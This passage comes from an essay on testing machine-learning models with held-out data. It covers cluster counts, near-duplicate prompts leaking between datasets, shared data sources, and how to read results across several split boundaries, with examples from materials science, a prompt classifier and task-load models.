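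If an algorithm draws the boundaries, the number and size of the clusters also affect the result. *Assessing data-driven predictions of band gap and electrical conductivity* (2024) points out that more clusters make it more likely that similar materials end up in both training and test data. *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* (Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues, 2022) raises a related concern about how unequal cluster sizes affect the score. Repeating the test with a few different numbers of clusters would show whether a result depends on the number chosen.

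Near-duplicates need a separate search because they may not show up in average distances. Fomin found that 10.5 per cent of prompts, all benign, had exact duplicates in another dataset. Fomin writes that holding out a dataset eliminates this leak, but copies of its prompts can remain in the other datasets, so the classifier may have trained on some of the benign prompts in its held-out test. Removing the copies would probably lower the held-out score, and Fomin expects the gap to widen.

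Shared sources are harder to detect from the data alone, but researchers can list, for each domain, who or what produced the inputs, wrote the labels and cleaned the data. In the web-agent benchmark, nearly every entry would be the same for all five websites.

When a paper reports results for several boundaries, readers can see that they still have to choose which results to rely on. *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* describes 11 tests and orders the three main ones by difficulty, with data from other laboratories as the hardest. *MOOD* advises against weighting all splits equally in an average when some are much further from the training data than others. For the task-load models, a developer adding another game in the same laboratory would look first at the AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.79, measured with one game held out. A company planning to use the models with new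 people and equipment should pay more attention to the AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.58.
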